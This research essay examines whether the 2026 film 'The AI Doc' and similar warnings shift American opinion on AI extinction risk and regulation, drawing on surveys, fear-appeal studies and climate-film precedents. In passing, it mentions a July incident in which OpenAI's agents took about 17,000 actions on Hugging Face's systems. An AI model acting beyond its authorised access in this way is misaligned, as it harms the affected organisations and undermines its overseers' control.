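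Awareness rose by ten percentage points, or about 26 million American adults, between the last two surveys. *The AI Doc* came out in that period, but even if everyone who bought a cinema ticket had gone in unaware and come out aware, they would account for less than half of one percent of the rise. Home viewers would add to that, but nobody has published how many there were. The Observatory tentatively attributes the rise to faster progress in AI and to what it calls the "rogue AI summer" of 2026, which got a great deal of media attention.

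### Before and after the cinema release

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, happens to come closer to a before-and-after test. The center surveyed American adults from 17 February to 20 March, finishing a week before *The AI Doc* opened, and again from 16 June to 19 July. About 1,300 people took part in each round, and 1,241 took part in both. The center recruited the panel by random sampling, so it should resemble the population better than volunteers from a website that pays participants do.

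| Opinion | Feb–Mar | Jun–Jul | Change in points, with margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government action on AI regulation falls short | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Opposes new data centres locally | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

The first two changes could easily be due to chance. Among people who answered both times, support for regulation rose slightly more, by 3.4 points, but the margin of error still includes zero. The share of people who said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% before the release and 76% afterwards, so there is no sign of a general surge in attention that spring.

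The panel recorded a large rise in opposition to data centres among supporters of both parties, which shows that it could detect a large shift in opinion. But data centres cause local disputes over land, water and electricity, and people can oppose them without ever having thought about extinction. The rise is therefore very weak evidence that a film about catastrophic risk changed people's views.

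The flat results are equally weak evidence that *The AI Doc* had no effect. Based on US ticket sales, two surveys of this size would together include about one person who had seen the film in a cinema. The Annenberg surveys also included no questions about extinction or about any film. Their results are evidence against a large change in general attitudes to AI over those four months, whatever the cause.

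This is compatible with the Observatory's rising trend. People can name AI more readily as a possible cause of extinction while their overall expectations stay the same, especially if they also expect it to help with medical research, as 57% of the Annenberg panel did. The surveys also ran at different times. The Annenberg interviews ended on 19 July, before the full story of the Hugging Face breach came out around the beginning of August, shortly before or during the Observatory's latest survey.

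### The Netflix release and the September news

Netflix added *The AI Doc* on 15 September, making it available to far more people. Days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety covered the resignation in its newsletter that month, as public attention to AI risk surged. On the day of the Netflix release, The News International reported in *Netflix’s ‘The AI Doc’ sparks questions over its release timing* (2026) that the timing had raised questions.

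Coxon and the film's interviewees gave much the same warning, so if more Americans feared extinction in October than in August, either could explain the increase. Comparing Netflix subscribers who watched the film with those who didn't wouldn't separate the two effects, because someone alarmed by the resignation would have had good reason to look for a film about AI that week.

The news may also have made the film more convincing. Engagious's focus groups found catastrophic risks much more plausible after hearing about the Hugging Face incident. Viewers who had just read about Coxon may similarly have taken Roher's interviewees more seriously than a cinema audience did in March. If so, the effects of the film and the resignation can't be neatly separated, because neither would have had the same effect alone.

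Influences on public opinion are even harder to separate in surveys taken after 12 October, when Netflix released *AI Gone Wild*. The documentary reconstructs the two days in July when OpenAI's agents took about 17,000 actions on Hugging Face's systems. Netflix subscribers could then watch two AI documentaries there, one of them about an event that had already frightened people when it was in the news.

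A researcher could still isolate the effect of *The AI Doc* by paying a randomly chosen half of a large panel to watch it in a particular week, since both halves would be exposed to the same news. Suppose 40% of the paid half and 2% of the others watched, and belief in catastrophic risk rose by 1.9 points more in the paid half. Dividing 1.9 by the 38-point difference in viewing gives an effect of five points on the people who watched because of the payment. The study would be expensive because reliably detecting a 1.9-point gap would take about 10,000 people in each half.

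### Does believing in the risk raise support for laws?

Campaigners hope that people who accept the danger will want governments to act, and in surveys people who hold the first view do tend to hold the second. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed answers that 1,099 American adults gave in the summer of 2023. They measured perceived risk by asking how far people agreed that AI was likely to cause extinction and might harm them personally, other Americans or future generations. They also asked about slowing AI development and banning some kinds of AI, including AI smarter than humans.

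After adjusting for age, politics, trust in government and several other characteristics, Bullock's team found that people whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher were 0.49 standard deviations more supportive of slowing AI and 0.59 more supportive of bans. On the survey's seven-point scales, someone who rated the risk 1.6 points higher was typically about 0.8 points more in favour of slowing AI and one point more in favour of bans.

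If the link between perceived risk and support for bans were entirely causal, a message that raised perceived risk by 0.2 standard deviations, roughly the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, would raise support by about 0.12. If a quarter of that remained after two or three months, the effect would be 0.03, which very few surveys could detect.

The causal effect is probably smaller still, because other things can produce the same link. Someone who dislikes new technology may both fear AI and want to ban it. Someone who wants to stop AI companies for economic reasons may agree with any negative survey statement about their product. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. In this survey, agreeing with a statement always counted towards higher perceived risk and more support for bans, but one of the three statements about slowing AI was reversed. A habit of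 agreeing would therefore strengthen the link with bans more than the link with slowing AI, and the link with bans was indeed stronger. It may also have been stronger because fear matters more for drastic measures.

Extinction was one of the four risks in the index, and people agreed with it least, averaging 3.9 out of 7 compared with 5.1 for harm to future generations. The index's link with policy support could therefore depend mainly on ordinary harms, and a film that raised belief in extinction alone might do less than the model implies. People who trusted the government to regulate AI were more supportive of both slowing it and banning it, so a film that built support for these policies by frightening viewers could lose some of that support if it also made politicians look helpless.

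A much larger survey has the same limitation. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary AI regulations. The proposals varied randomly in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would write them, and whether they were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation, and this preference was stronger among people who saw AI as a risk to society. But Lundgren and Tallberg randomised only the content of the proposals, not people's fear of AI, so the difference between more and less fearful people is a correlation.

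Their results on international rules are discouraging for filmmakers who end with a call for a treaty. Respondents in five of the countries preferred international regulation, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. A treaty would depend most on these two countries. The proposals dealt with AI at work, in policing and in war, so people might answer differently if asked about extinction.

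Some studies measure policy support before and after a warning. In the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI*, the share of respondents who said that AI companies should pause the training of more powerful systems for six months rose from 24% to 39%. Support for a government-imposed pause, if the companies didn't act, rose from 22% to 35%. These large changes reverse the usual pattern in climate research, where policy support changes less than belief. A pause was a new idea in April 2023, so few people had a settled opinion about it.

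Several of the items also explicitly argued for a pause. Support afterwards was highest, at 54%, among people who had seen CNN's and CNBC's interviews about a pause. Those people may have accepted an expert's recommendation without first becoming convinced of the danger. A film that ends with a specific demand could win support in the same way, but the result should not be counted as evidence that fear of extinction leads to support for a pause.

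An experiment with 1,200 Americans had a control group, which makes it more informative than studies without one. A fearful message raised perceived risk the most, but a hopeful message raised support for regulation more, partly by convincing people that regulation would work. If perceived risk were the main cause of policy support, the fearful message should have raised support for regulation the most too. The fearful message did have the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about AI policies and a petition, but they did not report those results in the main text of their paper.

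Engagious found that its participants backed all six of its proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, and two-thirds of the Annenberg panel already thought the government had done too little. Greater fear can't add much to majorities like these. It could have more effect on support for demanding measures such as a pause, which fewer than a quarter of the Observatory's participants clearly supported before they saw a warning. Conservatives in the focus groups accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation", so a survey with questions only about regulation in general could miss a change in what viewers would accept.

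## Do frightening films lead to action or to fatalism?

A viewer frightened by a documentary about extinction might call a member of Congress, or might decide that it's too late and watch something else. The psychologists Schwarz and Clore, cited in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a review of road-safety messages, pointed out that knowing someone is afraid isn't enough to predict what they will do next, which could be anything from checking the forecast to running away.

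Health campaign researchers have argued since the 1950s about what determines whether frightening messages lead people to action or to fatalism. One influential answer is the extended parallel process model, which communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992.

### Threat first, then efficacy

Witte (1995) explains in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* that people judge a warning in two steps. They first consider how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems small, they stop there and the message has no effect. In 1988, American officials advised 80 million households to test their homes for radon, a gas that can cause lung cancer. The tests were cheap and easy, but the public hardly responded because few people felt in danger.

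People who do feel threatened then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to control the danger, for example by wearing sunscreen. If they see no way to avoid the danger, they try to control their fear instead, and may deny the danger, refuse to think about it or turn against whoever warned them. In either case, the greater the threat they feel, the more strongly they react. When a message offers no remedy, people rely on what they already believed about their chances.

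Witte calls the moment when threat starts to outweigh efficacy the critical point. The model predicts that more fear will produce less action after that point.

### One film with two endings

Suppose a nurse rates the threat from AI at 3 out of 10 and her chance of doing anything useful about it at 4. She then watches a film that raises her threat rating to 8.

In one version, the last interviewee says that companies are racing each other, countries are too, and nobody can risk stopping. The film then ends on a shot of a sleeping child. The nurse has learned nothing about remedies, so her efficacy score stays at 4, well below her threat score. Witte's model predicts that she will start managing her fear, perhaps by deciding that the experts were exaggerating or by skipping the next article she sees about AI.

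In the other version, the same interviewee describes a bill that would require companies to get a licence before training very powerful systems. The film explains how inspectors would enforce it, shows parents whose calls persuaded their representative to support it, and gives a number to ring. If all this raises the nurse's efficacy to 9, the model predicts that she will ring.

A half-convincing remedy might not be enough. If this ending raised the nurse's sense of efficacy only to 6, the threat would still outweigh it, and she would look away. At that level of efficacy, a gentler film that left her rating the threat at 5 would get her to act. Her brother, who believed the film's optimists and rates the threat at 1, would ignore both endings.

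The numbers make the model look more exact than it is. Nobody knows how to weigh an efficacy score of 6 against a threat score of 5. When a message fails, a defender of the model can always say that efficacy must have been too low.

The model also fits personal precautions, such as wearing sunscreen, better than political action. The nurse can protect her own skin, but her phone call achieves something only if other people call too and the government responds. Witte lists angry protests by people living next to a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear, but a campaigner for an AI treaty would welcome similar protests.

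An experiment comparing the two endings would need a third group that watched an unrelated film. If viewers of the hopeless ending supported the bill less than that group did, the film would have backfired. If they supported it more than the third group but less than viewers of the hopeful ending, the hopeless ending would have weakened the film's effect without reversing it.

### Whether frightening messages backfire

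Psychologists have made similar comparisons many times, mostly about health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of d = 0.29 compared with milder messages or none. The average person who received a frightening message therefore scored higher on these measures than about 61% of the comparison group.

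Messages that included a statement about efficacy had about twice the effect of those that didn't (0.43 against 0.21). Offering a remedy therefore helps, as Witte expected, but messages without one still had a positive effect on average. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no kind of message, audience or recommended action for which frightening people clearly backfired on average. The closest to a backfire was in a group of 18 samples where the message mentioned death and asked people to give up something they took pride in. The average effect in that group was −0.11, which could easily be chance.

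That is somewhat reassuring for filmmakers worried by the mortality-avoidance argument of Trippenbach and colleagues, but mentioning death may still make messages less effective. Among samples that researchers questioned on the same day, messages that used the word "death" averaged 0.16, compared with 0.34 for the rest.

Results varied widely between samples, and some fit Witte's model very well. In Wong and Cappella's 2009 study of anti-smoking messages, threats had no effect (−0.01) among 277 people who received little reassurance about quitting and a large effect (0.81) among 278 who received more. In other samples, efficacy statements made no difference. Studies that included them may have differed in other ways, such as asking people to do something easier.

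Tannenbaum's team also compared very frightening messages with moderately frightening ones in 21 samples. The difference was −0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.3. A director probably gains little by making a frightening film more frightening, though the estimate is too imprecise to show whether Witte's critical point exists.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and recorded what people actually did. In those experiments, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Very few experiments qualified, and studies across the field rarely measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, only one of which measured it. In that study, frightening pictures and text made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

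These experiments are limited evidence about the effects of a film on AI. Only 13 of the 248 samples concerned the environment or society, although their average effect (0.24) was close to the overall average. Most researchers measured the effect on the same day. Participants had also agreed to sit through the message, whereas a frightened viewer at home can turn off the film. The analysis covered attitudes, intentions and behaviour, so it can't show how many people concluded that nothing could be done.

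### An alarming message in 63 countries

The largest test of an alarming message about a global danger comes from climate research. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short interventions or to a passage from *Great Expectations*. One deliberately gloomy intervention told people that if they worried mainly about starving polar bears and rising seas, they were "barely scratching the surface" of the terrors to come. It dwelt on consequences, much like the hopeless ending of the invented film.

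The gloomy message was the best of the 11 at getting people to share information. It raised willingness to post a fact about meat, dairy and carbon emissions on social media by 12.1%, and it worked even on people who mostly didn't believe in climate change.

The gloomy intervention did worse on policy. None of the interventions lowered average support for climate policies, but the gloomy one appeared to lower support among people whose initial belief in climate change was below about 65 out of 100. Few participants were that sceptical, since the average was nearly 86. Only a minority of Americans think AI is likely to cause extinction, so a similar effect would matter far more for a film about AI. The effect may not carry over, however, because people who reject climate science have often heard the case and made up their minds, while many people who don't expect an AI catastrophe have barely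 considered it.

The last task took real effort. Participants could search pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for one tree, up to a limit of eight, for each page a participant finished. People who had read the gloomy message appeared to complete fewer pages than those who had read Dickens.

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the message may have made planting a few trees seem futile, a kind of fatalism. But the interventions that reduced tree planting were the longest, so people may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the harmful effects remained and five other interventions now seemed to help. They asked readers of the gloomy message how helpless they felt before and after reading it, but they don't report in the main text whether helplessness rose or whether people who felt helpless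 planted fewer trees.

Another intervention, which resembled the hopeful ending, raised support for climate policy. It described problems that people had solved by acting together, such as the damage to the ozone layer, and protests that had led American governors to build charging stations for electric cars. No participant received both the gloomy message and the hopeful one, although a film with a call to action tries to combine them.

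The campaign around *The AI Doc* asks viewers to do several things, and they seem most likely to recommend the film to five other people. That takes a minute, and alarm seems to encourage it.

### Telling fatalism from worry

Fatalism is different from worry, though people often call any gloomy reaction fatalism. Someone who works full time for an AI treaty may worry more than anyone in the audience, and a true fatalist can be quite calm. A researcher would need to measure the two separately.

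| Reaction | What it means | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | The danger upsets the person | A rating from 0 to 10, before and after the film |
| Fatalism | The person thinks the outcome is fixed and action is pointless | Agreement that nothing anyone does could prevent an AI catastrophe |
| Resignation | The person has stopped trying, but may think others could succeed | Repeated questions over months about what they have given up doing |
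| Avoidance | The person turns away from the subject | Records of which articles and programmes they choose |

Avoidance is the easiest response to misread, because people who avoid a message might look in a survey as if it had never reached them. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts that in 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described people who respond to frightening messages by losing interest, forgetting what they heard or playing down the threat. Ted Tremper also described avoidance when he remarked that most people want to hear one thing about AI and never think about it again. Those people may believe that the problem has a solution and hope that somebody else is working on it.

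Surveys on climate change show how much the wording matters. Caroline Hickman and colleagues (2021) questioned 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 56% said that climate change made them think humanity is doomed. Some may have meant that nothing would help, which is fatalism, and others that governments are failing to do what would. Jennifer Marlon and colleagues (2019) separated kinds of doubt in an American survey. People who doubted that society was responding well enough tended to support climate policy more, while those who thought the climate was in the hands of God or nature tended to support it less.

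People avoid the news for several reasons, and most of those who avoid it don't cite helplessness. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of 48 countries and territories, 40% of people said they sometimes or often avoided the news. Of those, about two in five said it put them in a bad mood, and about one in five said there was nothing they could do with the information.

### What Americans think anyone can do about AI

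Polls on AI mostly measure beliefs related to fatalism rather than fatalism itself. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, found that most expected somebody to build superhuman AI, while some thought government or technical limits would prevent it. This measures whether people think the technology is inevitable, but people who think so can still expect humans to keep control of it.

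Other polls measure trust in government. According to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 36% of voters in a January Fox News survey were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, compared with 39% in 2023. The drop is small enough to be chance, but confidence is low. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll in which voters trusted neither party to handle AI adequately. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that a majority of Americans told the Pew Research Center they wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. This suggests they feel they lack control, though they were probably thinking more of chatbots and job applications than of extinction.

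Americans still ask for action. The consumer group Public Citizen, which campaigns for stronger rules, lists a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute in which 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development of AI. In the same poll, 17% said nobody should ever develop "expert-level" AI, and another 40% wanted a halt until developers had proved it safe enough. Convinced fatalists would have little reason to answer this way. Some respondents may have favoured strict rules while doubting that Congress would pass any, but that doubt is easier to change than a belief that the outcome is fixed.

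Only people who take catastrophic AI risk seriously can be fatalistic about it, and many don't. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), about four in ten voters said AI made them feel worried, a smaller share than three years earlier. When asked to choose the bigger worry, voters leaned towards economic disruption over AI escaping human control.

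The people most likely to be fatalistic are those in Jain's poll who thought AI was likely to cause extinction. More than nine in ten of them ranked other issues higher, but someone who expects extinction in 150 years would answer the same way. Pollsters could settle this by also asking whether governments could prevent a catastrophe if they tried, whether they will try, and whether people like the respondent can influence them. It would be a much bigger problem if a film made viewers doubt that governments could prevent a catastrophe than if it made them doubt that governments will try.

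### Why AI may be harder than smoking or climate

Viewers worried about AI can't reduce the danger themselves, as a smoker can by quitting or a driver can by slowing down. By Witte's reasoning, this should push frightened people towards denial. Witte places nuclear weapons fallout and reactor accidents in this category of high threat and low efficacy.

Private action may be less of an advantage than it seems, though. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a large comparison of climate strategies, found that telling people their carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, despite the popularity of such tools. Viewers of an AI film at least won't mistake a private action for a solution. Ringing Congress is also a single act, and Tannenbaum's team found that frightening messages worked better for one-off actions (0.43) than for repeated ones (0.21). A treaty,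 however, would take years of repeated pressure.

Short timelines make the threat seem greater and action seem less effective. Some people in *The AI Doc* say that children may not live to reach high school. A viewer who believes this could conclude that a treaty would come too late. But a deadline can also make people hurry, and a large part of the audience probably thinks the danger is too distant to worry about. The students in Budapest placed the worst outcomes at least a century away, so a nearer date might make them take the threat seriously.

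Disagreement among experts can affect both of Witte's judgements. When Daniel Roher asks his interviewees whether they would have a child today, Eliezer Yudkowsky says he won't, while the optimists call this the best time in history to be born, according to thezvi. A viewer who wants to stop worrying can pick an optimist, which lowers the perceived threat. Viewers who side with the pessimists find that the pessimists disagree about the remedy, since Yudkowsky's institute wants to stop development and Tristan Harris doesn't.

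Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says in the film that shutting AI down would work only if everyone agreed, including China. That may well be true, but it's discouraging to hear from one of the few people who could slow the race. The belief that nobody can stop also benefits a company that doesn't want to. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, leaves more room for hope when he says that the companies need the government's help to coordinate. A film could present the same race either as proof that nothing will work or as the reason a law is necessary.

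### Whether a policy demand is enough

Campaigners do have demands, including an international treaty, licensing, safety tests and liability. In its guide to *The AI Doc*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that continuing to build such systems will kill everyone and that current safety methods won't help, then calls for a treaty. In Witte's terms, this combines about as high a threat as anyone could describe with a specific remedy.

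The remedy has to be believable as well as specific. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that awareness of AI didn't lead directly to support for regulation, which depended more on trust, perceived risk and the credibility of institutions. A survey can't prove that credibility came first, but the finding fits the experiment with 1,200 Americans in which hope did more than fear to build support for regulation. The fearful message still raised support for a pause, so an appeal based on fear with little hope was weaker but still had an effect.

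Witte gives an example of what frightened people want to know. After the Chernobyl accident, European governments tried to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. In a poll of people living near two French nuclear stations, 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, and 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. An AI film might serve its audience better by spending its last twenty minutes on how inspectors could verify a treaty than by adding another expert's estimate of the odds of extinction.

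Even when a film offers a convincing remedy, viewers still need a reason to think that their own part matters. The climate-march cartoon increased people's faith in protest, but emails to Congress did not detectably rise. After watching *The Day After*, viewers felt less able to prevent a war but more inclined to act, which Witte's model doesn't predict. Apparently people can doubt that they will succeed and still want to be on the right side, at least according to what they tell researchers.

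Based on this evidence, I think an AI film that offers no remedy would probably still raise support for action among most people who watch it to the end, though perhaps only half as much as a film that offers a credible one. More support may be lost because people turn the film off, and hardly any of these experiments could measure how many do.

### How some viewers took the ending

A few people have published their reactions to the end of *The AI Doc*. They chose to watch the film and write about it, so their reactions show some possible responses but not which is typical.

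thezvi calls the closing appeal a standard pitch of the kind that ends many documentaries, and wouldn't blame anyone for rolling their eyes, but thinks that this time the world does need saving. The economist Tyler Cowen liked the film more than expected and rejected its ending, on the grounds that the national security establishment will make the final decisions whatever viewers do. Cowen's objection is about who has power. Someone could hold it and still be confident that things will turn out well, so it is low efficacy without any fatalism about the outcome.

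The Utah radio programme RadioWest introduced an interview with the directors in October by saying that what Roher learned had made him feel better "and also worse". Roher's fear didn't stop him from making a film and spending much of the year promoting it, but few viewers can act on their fear in that way.

Yung-Coak (2026), a seventeen-year-old in New Hampshire, gave Roher's film four stars out of five in *Are you an apocalyptist or an optimist?*, a review for a magazine that teenagers write and edit. Yung-Coak had learned a great deal but still felt "the same anxiety" as before, and withheld the fifth star because the film "lacked an overall solution". Roher ends the film by asking for a treaty and for calls to Congress. Either Yung-Coak did not consider these a solution, or they went by too quickly after all the interviews. Yung-Coak still told readers to watch the film so that they could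 face the future better, which suggests that it had not left the reviewer fatalistic.

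## Do warning films provoke backlash or divide people by party?

Some viewers turn against a warning instead of acting on it or losing hope. If Republicans turned against an AI film's message while Democrats moved towards it, the national average could stay flat even as the parties drew apart. Campaigners tend to call any such result backlash, but strictly the term means that a message moved people away from the position it argues for. This can happen when viewers resent being pushed or discover that a film exaggerated. Parties can also divide over an issue without any backlash.

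### Resentment, distrust and party loyalty

Reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm described in 1966, is the resistance people feel when someone seems to be taking a choice away from them. A viewer who is told she must call Congress tonight may get annoyed, think of reasons not to, and end up less willing to call than if she hadn't seen the film. This can happen regardless of her party. James Price Dillard and Lijiang Shen (2005) measured reactance as a mixture of anger and critical thoughts, both of which forceful wording tends to increase. To show that a film caused backlash through reactance, researchers would need to find anger and critical thoughts in viewers right after the film, and opinions further from its position than those of people who watched something else.

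Distrust usually takes longer to develop. A viewer may believe a film at first, then learn a month later that one of its most frightening claims was wrong and start to doubt the rest, even the parts that were right. A survey taken as viewers leave the cinema would be too early to detect this. Researchers would need to check later whether trust had fallen among viewers who learned of the mistake but not among similar viewers who didn't.

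Partisan sorting happens when views on an issue come to line up with party allegiance. Few people have time to study AI policy, so it is fairly sensible for them to rely on a party cue, a signal from a party or its leaders about which position supporters should take. If one party's leaders call for licences and the other's say licences would help China, their voters can drift apart without seeing a film or resenting anyone. Pollsters would see the gap between the parties grow over months or years, probably first among people who follow politics closely. To attribute this to a film, they would also have to show that the film started or sped up the change while politicians were talking about the same subject.

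### Whether warnings drive opponents away

The best-known experiment to find backlash is by Sol Hart and Erik Nisbet (2012). They gave 240 adults invented news stories about diseases that climate change might spread, and varied who the likely victims were. Compared with members of their own party in a control group, Democrats who read the stories supported climate policy more, while Republicans who read about distant victims supported it less. Jack Zhou (2016) also found that Republicans, especially those with a strong interest in politics, became more opposed to climate action after reading arguments for it.

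Hart and Nisbet's sample was small for the claim they made. After dividing 240 people by party and by story, they had at most a few dozen Republicans in each comparison, so a handful of unusual answers could have affected the results substantially.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) looked for similar reversals on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they corrected false or misleading claims on 52 topics, choosing partisan topics where people should resist most. No correction reliably made people more confident in the original claim. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) tested opinions as well as facts in three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. People who initially disagreed with the evidence generally moved a little towards it, as everyone else did.

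These findings don't quite refute Hart and Nisbet, who measured policy support on a subject Guess and Coppock didn't cover. A Republican can accept a corrected figure about temperatures and still oppose a carbon tax. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, whose earlier work made the backfire effect famous, later joined Porter and Wood to test corrections of Donald Trump's campaign claims. Trump's supporters accepted the corrections but liked him about as much as before. The newer work makes reversals look rare, but it also suggests that convincing people of a fact may have little political effect.

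Researchers have argued over reactance to climate messages too. Yanni Ma, Graham Dixon and Jay Hmielowski (2019) found that telling people how many climate scientists agree about global warming could provoke reactance, particularly in people who already doubted it. Sander van der Linden, Edward Maibach and Anthony Leiserowitz (2019) replied that such messages had raised belief among conservatives in their own data. Both could be right, because a message can irritate someone and still slightly persuade them.

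Very gloomy messages may be riskier for some audiences. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2011) gave 97 students an article on global warming that ended with either disaster or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is just became more sceptical of global warming after reading the disastrous ending. This was one small study, but the gloomy message in the 63-country experiment also seemed to lower policy support among doubters. A film about extinction could backfire with part of its audience, though probably not with most of it.

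There is little direct evidence on AI, and little of it compares the parties. At the Harvard event, very few people lowered their estimate of the risk. When Engagious played warnings from AI company leaders to focus groups, conservatives found them unconvincing, but that is not a backlash, which would have left them less worried than before.

Polls taken around the frightening AI news of September 2026 provide a rough national test of whether warnings backfire. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that favourable views of AI rose from 42% in early September to 46% in early October, while unfavourable views fell from 51% to 45%. These changes came during weeks of warnings that AI might kill everybody, so they are consistent with a backlash. But respondents may have been thinking of anything from chatbots to medical research, and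 two ordinary polls can differ by several points by chance. In other polls around the same time, most Americans said AI was developing too fast.

### Nine errors in *An Inconvenient Truth*

An English court case shows how opponents can use a film's mistakes against it. In 2007, the government decided to send *An Inconvenient Truth* to every state secondary school in England. Stuart Dimmock, a lorry driver and school governor from Kent, went to the High Court to stop it. He argued that Al Gore's film was political propaganda. English law forbids schools to promote partisan political views and requires them to present political issues in a balanced way.

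Mr Justice Burton ruled in October that schools could show the film if teachers also received guidance notes. He accepted that its account of the causes and likely effects of climate change was "broadly accurate". But he listed nine points on which Gore had departed from mainstream science, and put the word "errors" in inverted commas. For instance, the film suggests that the sea might rise by up to 20 feet in the near future. Melting ice could raise it that far, but over millennia, and the judge called the scene "distinctly alarmist". Gore also said that polar bears were drowning while swimming long distances to find ice. The only study the court heard about had found four drowned bears after a storm.

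The government had won the right to use the film, but the BBC's headline was about the nine errors. Critics of climate science have quoted the number ever since, usually without mentioning the judge's view of the film as a whole. A High Court judge's list of errors is easy to remember and much more useful to an opponent than a general complaint about exaggeration.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the ruling changed what the film's viewers believed. The nearest evidence comes from a later controversy, in 2009, when someone published emails stolen from climate researchers and critics took them as proof of misconduct. Leiserowitz and colleagues (2013) found that the affair had reduced Americans' trust in climate scientists, but mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values. If Gore's errors had a similar effect, they mostly gave doubters a better reason to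 doubt. That would still matter, because those were the people climate campaigners most needed to persuade.

Several of Gore's errors made possible events sound imminent. AI documentaries are more exposed to this problem than climate films, because how soon the danger will arrive is a large part of their argument. Some people in *The AI Doc* say that children may not live to reach high school, and no judge today could call that an error. But if those children are alive in 2040, critics will be able to use the clip against every later warning, even if the speakers said "may" each time. A film that gave a range of dates and explained what would change its experts' minds would give critics less to use.

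A proper test would need three groups: one that watches the film, one that watches it and then reads an accurate list of its mistakes, and one that watches something unrelated. If people who read the list ended up less worried than those who never saw the film, its exaggerations would have backfired.

### How climate change became a party issue

Climate change became more of a party issue in America over time. In 1988, the Republican George H. W. Bush campaigned for president on a promise to fight the greenhouse effect. In Gallup polls from the late 1990s, a little under half of each party's supporters said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with around four in ten Republicans.

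*An Inconvenient Truth* did not cause the partisan divide over global warming, although Al Gore was an obvious party cue, having narrowly lost the presidency as the Democratic candidate in 2000. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2006, more than half of Democrats but only about a quarter of Republicans blamed human activity for global warming. The film was still spreading to cinemas at the time, so hardly any respondents could have seen it.

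The first signs of the split appeared even earlier, in 1997, when the Clinton administration campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol, an international treaty to cut emissions, with Gore as one of its main advocates. Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser (2000) compared national surveys from before and after that autumn's debate. Overall opinion had barely changed, but the gap between the parties had widened because strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's view and strong Republicans hadn't. Gore may well have helped to divide Americans over the climate, but that division began nine years before the film.

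Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied news coverage to help explain why many Republicans doubt climate science. In *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?* (2018), they analysed decades of American climate stories and found that politicians had become an increasingly common source of messages. Messages from Democratic politicians were more common than those from Republican leaders or organised sceptics, who are usually said to have taught Republican voters to doubt the science. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), they compared that coverage with a measure of climate scepticism built from nearly 200 polls between 2001 and 2014. Their results suggest that Republicans were reacting partly against what they heard from Democrats.

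Such patterns over time can't prove cause and effect, since Democrats may have spoken up more when they saw public support slipping. An experiment by Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022) also gives some reason for caution. People read climate articles over several weeks, and those about party conflict had no measurable effect on their beliefs. But reading a few articles may not be comparable to decades of real coverage.

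If Merkley and Stecula are right, *An Inconvenient Truth* probably added to the divide, because every interview with Gore about the film also put a Democrat demanding action in the news. The divide began before the film and kept growing for years after it left cinemas, when Barack Obama was president and Congress was fighting over a climate bill. The film doesn't seem to have divided the people who saw it, since carbon offset sales rose just as much near cinemas in conservative areas as elsewhere.

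### Whether views on AI are sorting by party

From 2021, Pew found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI, but the gap had closed by June 2025. Clearer Thinking, which publishes research on psychology and decision-making, found no significant link between political alignment and overall concern about AI in American data from October 2025.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed people before and after *The AI Doc* was in cinemas and found that overall opinion on regulation hardly changed. If the film or its publicity had divided people by party, the gaps between parties in the survey results should have grown.

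| Opinion | Democrats, Feb–Mar to Jun–Jul | Republicans, Feb–Mar to Jun–Jul | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% to 80% | 53% to 58% | 24 to 22 |
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | 45% to 41% | 38% to 36% | 7 to 5 |
| Opposes new data centres locally | 57% to 69% | 39% to 54% | 18 to 15 |

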